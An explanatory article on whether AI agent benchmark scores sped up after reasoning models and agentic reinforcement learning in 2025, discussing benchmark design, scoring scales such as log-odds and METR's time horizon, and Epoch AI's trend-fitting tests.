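# Did progress on AI agent benchmarks speed up after reasoning models and agentic reinforcement learning in 2025?

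## What changed in 2024 and 2025, and what would count as acceleration

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a task, acts through a tool, receives the result and selects its next action, until it finishes or runs out of steps. The tool may be a search engine, a web browser, a desktop computer or a shop's order database. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control code that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a way to check each outcome, and an agent's score is usually the share of tasks it completes.

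Scores on these benchmarks rose fast in 2025, after AI companies changed how they train models in two ways. From September 2024 they released models that reason at length before answering, and within months they were also releasing models trained on tasks that require many actions in a row. The new training may have sped up progress, but a fast rise in scores counts as acceleration only if they were rising more slowly before.

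### What the benchmarks test

In web research, the agent has to find a fact. An easy example, from OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), is finding what percentage of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden. The agent searches, opens pages until it finds a medal table, and does the division. The BrowseComp benchmark has 1,266 much harder questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that human trainers wrote them to be difficult to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify.

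Website navigation requires the agent to make changes as well as find information. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. In one task, the agent must look up Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on a map, plan an efficient route and write it to a file in a code repository. Only the final state of the repository is checked, so any sequence of clicks that produces the right file counts as a success.

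Desktop tasks extend this to ordinary software. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) includes an example from the OSWorld benchmark in which a user has saved the first week's slides from a Python course and wants the PDFs for the remaining weeks downloaded into the same folder with their file names unchanged. OpenAI's agent works from screenshots and uses a virtual mouse and keyboard.

In customer-service benchmarks, the agent must also deal with a customer. For example, a customer might want to exchange a pair of shoes for another size, and the agent must look up the order, check that the shop's rules allow the exchange, and then make it by calling the shop's software. One such benchmark, τ-bench (also written tau-bench), has a retail and an airline version, and a second language model plays the customer.

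The scaffold affects scores on all of these benchmarks. In WebArena, for instance, a developer can show the agent a web page as a screenshot, as raw HTML or as a compact outline of the page's buttons, links and text. The agent can click by giving screen coordinates or by naming a numbered element, such as "element 1582". These are different problems, so the same model can get different scores on the same 812 tasks.

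### Reasoning models and agentic reinforcement learning

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's first was o1, released as a preview. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to break problems into simpler steps, notice its own mistakes and try another approach when the current one fails. Its accuracy rose with more of this training and with more test-time compute, the computation spent while the model works on a problem. On a 2024 mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, and the same model scored 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function.

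In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries one task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25. REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of this type, can subtract that average as a baseline, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update then raises the probability of the actions in the two successes and lowers the probability of those in the six failures, in proportion to the weights. Some useless clicks in a successful attempt get reinforced along with the useful ones, and it takes many attempts for the difference to show.

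What makes the training "agentic" is the length of the attempt. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast it with the older practice of training on human preferences, where the model produces one response, receives one reward and the episode ends. The quantity to maximise there is just the expected reward of a response, E[r(a)]. For an agent it becomes

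E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the expected sum of rewards over all the steps t of an attempt. Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜ is the action that the model takes in it, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. The agent sees only part of the state (the page on screen, say, but not the database behind it), and each action changes what it will face next. Many of the individual rewards may be zero. In the set-up of *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a system for training agents over many turns, the environment returns a single score between 0 and 1 after the last turn.

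OpenAI has described how this worked for two early products. For deep research, its web-research agent, OpenAI built new sets of browsing tasks, some with known answers and others with a grading rubric, and used a reasoning model to grade the attempts. Operator, which carries out tasks in a browser, needed more preparation. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning on specialised data first taught the model to read a screen and click accurately, and reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events.

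Training agents with reinforcement learning requires a way to check their work, and so does benchmarking them. The tasks on which labs can most easily train agents are therefore similar to the tasks on which researchers can most easily test them, which is one reason to be careful about treating a benchmark score as a measure of agents in general.

### The releases from September 2024 to July 2025

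The labs' own announcements give the following dates.

| Date | Release | Reasoning model? | Training to use tools or act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | Yes | No browsing or function calling at launch |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), with computer use | No | Yes, on a few simple programs |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | GPT-4o base, with reasoning added by reinforcement learning | Yes, partly by reinforcement learning |
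| 2 February 2025 | Deep research | Yes, an early o3 | Yes, by reinforcement learning on browsing |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Yes | Yes, by reinforcement learning, in general-purpose models |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Yes, same family as o3 | Yes, combining Operator and deep research |

These developments arrived separately and not in a neat sequence, so no single row cleanly marks the start of a new era.

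OpenAI (2024) launched o1-preview without web browsing or, for developers using the programming interface, function calling, a standard way for a model to operate tools. Whatever its strengths in mathematics, it was poorly suited to running agents. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presented a model that could operate a desktop from screenshots. It contrasted this model with "reasoning models like OpenAI o1-preview", which the model beat on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Anthropic had trained the model's computer use on a handful of simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill generalised. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* does not specify whether the training involved reinforcement learning.

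Operator is even harder to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes its model as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning from reinforcement learning. So it had agent training and reasoned between actions, but OpenAI built it on a model from before the reasoning series. Ten days later, OpenAI released deep research, which combined agent training with a model from the reasoning series. *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained a version of the then unreleased o3 on browsing tasks with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1.

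These were specialised products. In April, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, general models trained to use tools and to decide when to use them. OpenAI also increased both the computing power for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at the time of use about tenfold. In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, but left developers on the old version. ChatGPT agent then combined Operator's browser skills with deep research's research skills (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places the agent's model in the o3 family.

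Agents also ran for longer. Deep research took 5 to 30 minutes per question, and OpenAI found that its pass rate rose with the number of tool calls it could make. Anthropic had reported a similar effect in October 2024, when allowing Claude more steps raised its OSWorld score from 14.9% to 22.0%.

Seven months separate o1-preview from o3, and the most plausible date for a change in the rate of progress depends on the task. For web research, February 2025 is a better guess than September 2024, since o1-preview could not browse. For desktop use, October 2024 and January 2025 are both reasonable. An analyst who tries every candidate date and reports the one with the sharpest bend in the trend will sometimes report a change that did not happen.

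### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that agents "accelerated" in 2025 may mean that scores rose, that they jumped once, that they now rise faster than they used to, or that the new training caused whichever of these happened. A simple equation keeps the first three apart. Let y(t) be the best score to date at time t, on some suitable scale, and let t₀ be the date of the suspected change. Then

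y(t) = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − t₀)·D,

where D is 0 before t₀ and 1 from then on. The old pace is b. A one-time jump, or level shift, shows up as a positive c. A lasting increase in pace, which is what acceleration means in the rest of this discussion, shows up as a positive d, and the new pace is b + d. Scores can rise with c and d both at zero.

Two scores are enough to establish a rise if they measure the same thing, but they fail to do so more often than one might expect. When OpenAI tested deep research on GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions, it found the answers widely leaked online and blocked several sites so that the agent could not read them there. On τ-bench, OpenAI noticed that some retail runs went wrong because the simulated customer made errors, and it also reported results with a better model playing the customer. Scores from before and after such changes are not strictly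 comparable, even under the same benchmark name.

Distinguishing a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress takes more data and, above all, more time. For example, the best scores on two benchmarks might both start 2024 at 20 and gain 10 points that year. On the first, a new training method adds 15 points early in 2025, and progress otherwise continues at 10 points a year. The second has no jump but gains 25 points a year from January 2025. Both reach 55 at the end of 2025, so the two patterns look the same in year-end scores.

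| | Start of 2024 | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, same pace | 20 | 30 | 55 | 65 |
| No jump, faster pace | 20 | 30 | 55 | 80 |

At the end of 2025 the two histories look identical, and in both the annual gain has gone from 10 points to 25. Only the following year separates them. More frequent readings during 2025 would help, but less than it seems, because the best score to date always moves in steps: it stays flat until somebody beats the record. With few releases, a steeper slope and a single large step are hard to tell apart. A convincing case for acceleration needs several records on each side of the suspected date, and it needs the higher pace to persist well after the first new models have had their effect. (The example also assumes that 10 points always represent the same amount of progress, which is not true of percentages near 0 or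 100.)

Some trends do pass this kind of test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress, including a composite index of many benchmarks and the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. On three of the four, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. This is good evidence of acceleration on those three measures, but Epoch AI cautions that they lean towards programming and mathematics. None of the four tests browsing or desktop use, so the question is still open for most of the tasks described above.

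The equation cannot show what caused an acceleration. A positive d at the right date would be expected whether progress sped up because of agentic reinforcement learning, reasoning, or larger budgets of steps and computing power. Epoch AI notes that its own result has this problem, because heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so "reasoning model" is partly a label for all three. To credit one ingredient, researchers would have to vary it alone, for example by running the same base model with and without agent training, in the same scaffold and with the same number of steps. Operator's switch from GPT-4o to o3 in May 2025 does not isolate the effect of reasoning, even though the product stayed the same, because the models differed in much more than reasoning. For instance, o3 had already been trained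 to use tools.

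## Choosing a scale on which two rates of progress can be compared

Measuring acceleration means comparing two rates, so a unit of progress has to be worth the same before and after the suspected change. Percentage points don't meet this requirement, because a ten-point gain from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of an agent's failures, while one from 89% to 99% removes ten in every eleven.

### Points, log-odds and error rates

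The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A rate of 50% is 0 on this scale, 73% is about +1 and 27% is about −1, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. Suppose the best score on a benchmark starts at 5% and rises by 1.5 log-odds units every year, which multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by about 4.5 each time.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
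|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2.94 | −1.44 | 0.06 | 1.56 | 3.06 |
| Score | 5% | 19.1% | 51.4% | 82.6% | 95.5% |
| Gain in points | | 14 | 32 | 31 | 13 |
| Share of failures removed | | 15% | 40% | 64% | 74% |

The pace of improvement in this example never changes, but an analyst who measured it in points after the second year would find that the yearly gain had more than doubled, from 14 points to 32, and two years later would find a sharp slowdown. This matters for 2025 because some agent benchmarks began that year with low scores, such as Claude's 14.9% on OSWorld, in the range where steady improvement starts to produce large gains in points.

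The curve is S-shaped because a weak agent can solve only the easiest tasks, a middling one has many tasks near the limit of its ability, and a strong one has few left to solve. Converting scores to log-odds straightens only a logistic curve, so it corrects too much or too little on a benchmark whose task difficulties produce a different shape. It also magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. On a 100-task benchmark, one extra success adds 0.04 to the log-odds at a score of 50% and 0.23 at 95%, and a score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds.

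Error-rate reduction is the share of the remaining failures that a new system removes. Moving from 80% to 90%, or from 90% to 95%, halves the failures. Near the top of a benchmark, this measure agrees closely with log-odds, where each halving is worth about 0.7 units. Near the bottom it is misleading, because doubling a score from 5% to 10% removes only about 5% of the failures. As a result, steady improvement looks like acceleration across the whole range of scores, as the last row of the table shows.

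### When a perfect agent cannot score 100%

Some benchmark tasks are impossible, and some checkers reject correct work. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports a review of 229 WebArena tasks that found annotation errors in 75 and evaluation problems in another 59. The reviewers concluded that scores would level off at around 80%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also audited five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the failures it re-examined had been scored incorrectly, because the agent had done the task acceptably or the task itself was broken.

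If a fifth of the tasks in the steady example above are impossible, scores cannot exceed 80%, and the reported scores are 4%, 15%, 41%, 66% and 76%. The yearly gains in log-odds are then 1.46, 1.35, 1.03 and 0.51, which looks like a slowdown even though progress was steady. The share of failures removed each year rises from 12% to 30% to 42%, then falls back to 30% because the impossible tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

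The remedy is to rescale the score p to (p − g)/(c − g), where g is the score that an agent gets without any skill and c is the ceiling. Epoch AI used this correction for one of its four measures. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of c. With c correctly set at 80%, the gains in the last two years of the example are 1.5 each. With c at 78%, they are 1.6 and then 2.2, an apparent acceleration, and with c at 85%, they are 1.3 and then 0.9, an apparent slowdown. Because an error of two points in the ceiling can change the conclusion, scores close to it should carry little weight.

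Benchmarks can also have a floor above zero. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks are intentionally unsolvable and that an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be wrong, though, because an agent that tries to help and makes a forbidden change fails those tasks. The same study found that 13 of the 46 problems in OSWorld's Chrome section had broken because live websites had changed since the benchmark was created. A benchmark's ceiling can therefore fall over time and hide some of agents' progress.

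It is hard to say how many benchmarks need this treatment. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the rates are higher where environments and grading are more complicated. Agents can still pass many flawed tasks, so that figure does not imply a maximum score of 74%.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

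Even with the right ceiling, a log-odds unit on one benchmark need not equal a unit on another. Item response theory, the statistics behind many educational tests, deals with this by separating the candidate from the question. In its two-parameter form, the probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a probability. Ability, θ, belongs to the agent. Difficulty, b, belongs to the task and is the ability at which an agent succeeds half the time. Discrimination, a, is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. An agent one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1, 88% if a is 2, and only 62% if a is 0.5. Low discrimination means that luck matters a good deal, as it might when a simulated customer behaves erratically.

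Rearranged, the formula is ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b). As long as a and b stay fixed, changes in log-odds are proportional to changes in ability, so the ratio of the new pace to the old can be calculated without knowing a. Log-odds therefore work for a before-and-after comparison on a single benchmark, but not when an analyst splices two benchmarks together. If discrimination (a) is 1 on the old benchmark and 2 on its replacement, ability that grows by one unit a year appears as one log-odds unit a year before the switch and two after it, so the pace seems to double.

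*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) fitted this model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as one large question. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. The method works only if different models have been scored on some of the same benchmarks, so the researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and the researchers set them using an older benchmark, WinoGrande. Changing the zero or unit doesn't change the ratio of two rates of improvement, so it is meaningful to say that models are improving twice as fast, though not that one model is twice as able as another.

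The drawback of a general index is its assumption that a single number captures what a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If labs shifted their effort towards agents in 2025, progress on agent tasks could have sped up more than the index shows.

### The time horizon

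METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures difficulty in a unit that needs no arbitrary choice of zero: the time a skilled person takes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve of an agent's success rate crosses 50%. The curve is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(log₂h − log₂t),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β is the log-odds that the agent loses each time the task doubles in length. This is the item response model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. On METR's software and research tasks β averages about 0.6. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks, and would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

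The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's success rate on tasks of that length is about 50% on average, but it varies widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

When the log-odds of success on tasks of a given length rise steadily, the horizon grows exponentially. With β at 0.6, the 1.5 units a year in the earlier example amount to 2.5 doublings a year, or one every 4.8 months. Progress on this scale therefore accelerates when the doubling time gets shorter. A horizon that grows by more minutes each year may still be doubling at a constant rate.

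Horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Doublings of task length may not all be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty depends on human completion time. The relationship is close to a straight line on a log scale except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's usual curve fits worst for models of the GPT-4 era, which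 are the baseline for any comparison with 2025. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted estimated ability instead of the horizon. After rescaling, the result nearly matched METR's published trend, so that trend may be better read as a measure of ability than of task length in minutes.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time horizon to nine existing benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena. Fitting the curve properly requires results for separate tasks or groups of tasks, but many leaderboards publish only an overall score. For those, METR assumed a slope β of 0.6, as on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon h at which the average success rate predicted from the tasks' human completion times equalled the reported score.

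The assumed slope matters most when the score is far from 50%. On a benchmark where every task takes a person two minutes, an agent that scores 50% has a horizon of two minutes whatever the slope. An agent that scores 20% has a horizon of about 24 seconds if the slope β is 0.6, but only about 5 seconds if β is 0.3. The doubling time also depends on the slope. METR tested the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems for which it could estimate the real slope. That slope was well above 0.6, so the shortcut overstated how fast horizons had grown.

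The slope can also be far lower. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI responses to more than 12,000 examples of text-based job tasks. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for every tenfold increase in task length, compared with about 2 for METR (0.6 per doubling). On tasks of around an hour and a half, the success rate of frontier models rose from 60% to 70% in five quarters, or roughly 0.35 log-odds a year. Because the curve is so flat, this rise equals a doubling of task length every 2.7 months, which is fast by any published standard. Yet the failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. METR treats a horizon as meaningless if most models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling, and here the slope is about 0.08. These tasks called for written answers, so the finding doesn't establish the slope for browsing or desktop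 work, but it is a good reason not to assume one.

A wrong slope affects estimates of acceleration less than it affects the horizons themselves. If β is really 0.3 throughout, METR's method understates the pace before and after a given date by about the same factor, so the ratio between them stays about the same. This requires the slope to stay constant, which seems a fair assumption on METR's own tasks. When METR (2026) compared ways of fitting the curve, one slope shared by all models predicted unseen results best. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the link between length and difficulty weakened as models approached the top score, and the two rates can't be compared when that happens.

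With those reservations, METR found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software and reasoning, doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, which put computer use about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system grew much more slowly, doubling roughly every 20 months. METR treated video understanding separately because a video's length barely predicted how hard the questions were. No benchmark showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

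A wrong slope cannot easily explain such a large gap in level. Inaccurate mouse clicks could plausibly explain part of it, since OSWorld's developers found them in more than 75% of a sample of failures. That explanation works less well for WebArena, where agents can select elements by name. The similarity in growth rates is weaker evidence because METR still lacked task-level results for both benchmarks, used leaderboard scores from a mixture of scaffolds, and based OSWorld's task times on the lengths of recorded demonstrations. Epoch AI puts the median of those times at about 112 seconds, which is too short for OSWorld to support estimates of long horizons.

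The study is also limited because its comparison of computer use with other domains describes the frontier as of March 2025, only weeks after Operator and deep research came out. It therefore mostly records the earlier pace, against which later results can be compared.

### Which scale to use

For a benchmark that stayed the same, the best default scale is the log-odds of the ceiling-corrected score, using only scores between roughly 10% and 90% of the ceiling. Percentage points work almost as well between 30% and 70%, where each point equals 0.04 to 0.05 log-odds. Above 90%, the share of remaining failures removed gives nearly the same answer as log-odds and is easier to explain, if the analyst excludes invalid tasks. If one benchmark replaced another, only an item response model can join the two records, and it needs enough AI models tested on both. Using the time horizon is justified,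 despite its extra assumptions, where researchers have timed people on the tasks and shown that tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents.

The analyst should choose a scale before looking at the trend and then check the others, because they can disagree. If a benchmark's best score rises from 5% to 15% in one year and to 30% in the next, it gains 10 points and then 15, and removes 11% of the remaining failures and then 18%. Both measures show acceleration, but the gains in log-odds slow from 1.2 to 0.9. The score would have risen faster in points, but it would still be unclear whether ability had improved faster.

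Stretching the scale in the right places can turn any rising series of scores into a straight line, so more data on the same record would not fully settle whether progress sped up. Evidence that does not depend on the scale requires two groups of systems that climb through the same range of scores on the same benchmark. If models without reasoning took eighteen months to get from 20% to 40%, and reasoning models later took six months to cover the same range, the reasoning models improved faster on every scale.

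## Testing whether a trend changed pace

After choosing a scale, an analyst tests for acceleration by fitting several curves to the dated scores and finding which describes progress best. A more flexible curve always fits past scores at least as well as a simpler one, so a close fit alone is not enough to choose between them. For example, a line that may bend once can match any straight line by not bending.

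### Curves to try and ways to compare them

The test uses a list of benchmark scores and each model's release date. Analysts usually keep only the models that set a record when they came out, because a cheap, weaker model released late would lower the trend while adding little information about the best systems.

The equation given earlier, y(t) = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − t₀)·D, produces a single straight line if c and d are both zero. If only c is zero, the slope changes at the break point t₀, but the line cannot jump. If c and d are both free, the equation produces two lines with different slopes and a jump between them. The analyst can also sort models by type instead of date, so that a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same month belong to different lines. Smooth curves such as a quadratic have no t₀ because their pace rises continuously.

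One way to compare the curves is to measure how well each fits the data, with a penalty for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of scores. Lower values are better on both. A bent line has two more parameters than a straight one, the date of the bend and the new slope. With 17 scores, the bent line must reduce −2 ln L by more than 4 to have a lower AIC than the straight line, and by more than 5.7 to have a lower BIC.

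A more demanding method is to test how well each curve predicts later scores. In expanding-window cross-validation, the analyst fits each curve to the scores up to, say, June 2024, predicts the scores for the next six months, and records the errors. The analyst then adds the next score, refits every curve, and predicts again, until the data run out. The best curve has the smallest typical error.

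Forecasts can distinguish between curves that look the same on past data. Suppose the best score, in log-odds, is 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7 at four half-yearly dates. A straight line and a quadratic fitted to these scores differ by only 0.05 at each date, but half a year later the line predicts 2.20 and the quadratic 2.45. If the 1.7 was slightly high by luck, the quadratic shows an acceleration that didn't happen, and the next score will reveal that its forecast was too high.

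### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI applied this method to four measures of progress in an April 2026 study. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The researchers extended it back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The researchers built the other two with item response models. One was a mathematics index based on results on individual questions from several tests, including FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition. The other was based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

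They fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here roughly from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two independent lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Bent line | One or two segments, chosen by BIC | Constant, or changing once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + k ln t) | Rises, but ever more gently |
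| Quadratic | y = a + bt + kt² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + s)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises steadily, by more or less each year depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·eᵏᵗ | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(s − t) | Becomes infinite at date s |

The researchers didn't allow the smooth curves to bend downwards, so only the split and the bent line could have revealed a slowdown.

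The first training window closed in January 2024 for METR's horizon, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, which gave each curve at least four or five points to start from. The researchers chose in advance to use six-month forecasts as the main test, but they also measured errors over other periods, from the next release only to a full year ahead. To test how fragile the ranking was, they left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions, and listed as joint leaders any curves that ranked first in at least 5% of these trials. The main conclusions held in all four versions of each data set, including one that smoothed the steps between records so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

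The reasoning split, with its one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper, gave the best forecasts across the capabilities index, METR's horizon and mathematics combined. But on each measure, several of the upward-bending curves did about as well. Epoch AI therefore has good evidence against a single straight line, but much less evidence for any particular replacement. The choice affects predictions because a steeper straight line and an exponential soon diverge.

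This test also benefits from hindsight that a real forecast would lack. Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well, and it sorted models into reasoning and non-reasoning, a distinction that a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have used. Training windows that closed before September 2024 contained no reasoning models, so there was no second line to fit in those windows.

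### Why WeirdML showed no change

On WeirdML V2, a single trend line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that labs have concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on other kinds of work, whereas WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. If progress sped up only where labs trained for it, one would expect no change on WeirdML. The second is that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to establish the old pace. The first forecast was fitted to data ending four months after o1-preview came out, so every forecast began after reasoning models had arrived.

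WeirdML scores also rise slowly as models become more capable (low discrimination), which may have made a change of pace harder to see. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a model has to gain about 35 points on the capabilities index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Noise can therefore hide even a large change of pace for longer on WeirdML.

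If the lack of relevant training is the explanation, progress on browsing and desktop tasks should have sped up, because labs trained models heavily on them. If the short record is the explanation, WeirdML provides little evidence either way.

The three positive results lean towards programming and mathematics, so they can't replace tests of agents on browsing or desktop tasks. Epoch AI points out that computers can check answers in those two fields, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. Programs can also check the outcomes of many browsing and desktop tasks, which is a reason to expect some of the same speed-up, but the checking is more error-prone and each attempt takes longer.

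### Conflicting estimates for the capabilities index

Epoch AI has published two other estimates of the index's pace, and they disagree on both the date of the change and its size.

| Method | Records used | Before | After | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent line, capabilities index | 17, from December 2021 to November 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 8 April 2024, found by the fit |
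| Separate lines, capabilities index | 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning, from March 2023 to June 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024, when reasoning models appeared |
| Bent line, METR's time horizon | Models from 2019 to November 2025 | | 40% faster | October 2024, found by the fit |

Epoch AI fitted the bent line by trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend and keeping the one that left the smallest squared errors. The bent line scored better than a straight one on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4), where lower is better. Epoch AI converts the AIC gap into odds of 13.5 to 1 in favor of the bent line, although the standard correction for small samples would cut them to about 4 to 1. Repeating the fit on randomly resampled data (a bootstrap) gave a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the new pace to the old, and March 2023 to August 2024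 for the date of the bend.

That range ends about three weeks before the release of o1-preview, but reasoning models could still explain the acceleration. A jump in the trend in September 2024 could produce an apparent bend months earlier, which is a simpler explanation than an acceleration unrelated to reasoning models. In the separate-lines estimate, Epoch AI puts the reasoning trend at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning trend at about 132.6. A bent line cannot jump, so it can only reach the higher level by starting its steep segment early. If the reasoning trend is extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning trend in early February 2024.

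One data point may also have shifted the date of the bend. The data used to fit the bent line include Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024. Epoch AI's later data list a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. If the earlier entry combined the May date with the September version's results, it placed about 5 points of progress four months too early, and correcting it would probably move the bend later.

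The pace before the break is the least reliable part of both estimates. Of the 17 records used to fit the bent line, only six came before the break, and four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022. The other two, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are the only records from the two years before the break. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, which set a record in January 2022, runs from 94 to 127.

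The separate lines avoid those early models by starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, but the non-reasoning trend then depends heavily on GPT-4's score. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus set the next non-reasoning record almost a year later with 126.5. Non-reasoning models then gained 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A straight line through all ten non-reasoning records rises by 6.4 points a year, but without GPT-4 it rises by 10.8. The reasoning models' 14 points a year is more than double the first rate but only about 30% faster than the second.

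Leaving out GPT-4 is not obviously right either, because the series then starts just after a year in which the record barely moved. The size of the change in slope depends heavily on how one treats that year, but the jump is about 5 points with or without GPT-4. On this index, the evidence is therefore stronger for a one-time gain from reasoning models than for a doubling of the pace when they arrived. Part of the faster pace was already visible in non-reasoning models during 2024.

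### METR's 40%

Epoch AI applied the same bent-line method to the logarithm of METR's time horizon and found a 40% faster pace from October 2024 onward, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five.

The size of the speed-up also depends on the starting date. In the data that Epoch AI used, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 29.6 minutes for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, doubling about every 8 months. It then reached 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 4 months, so the pace roughly doubled. If the trend starts with GPT-2 in 2019 instead, the doubling time before October 2024 was a little over 6 months, and the speed-up is a bit more than 50%. This largely explains why one organisation reported both a 40% speed-up and a slope two to three times steeper, since the April 2026 study compared its curves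 with a trend that began in 2023.

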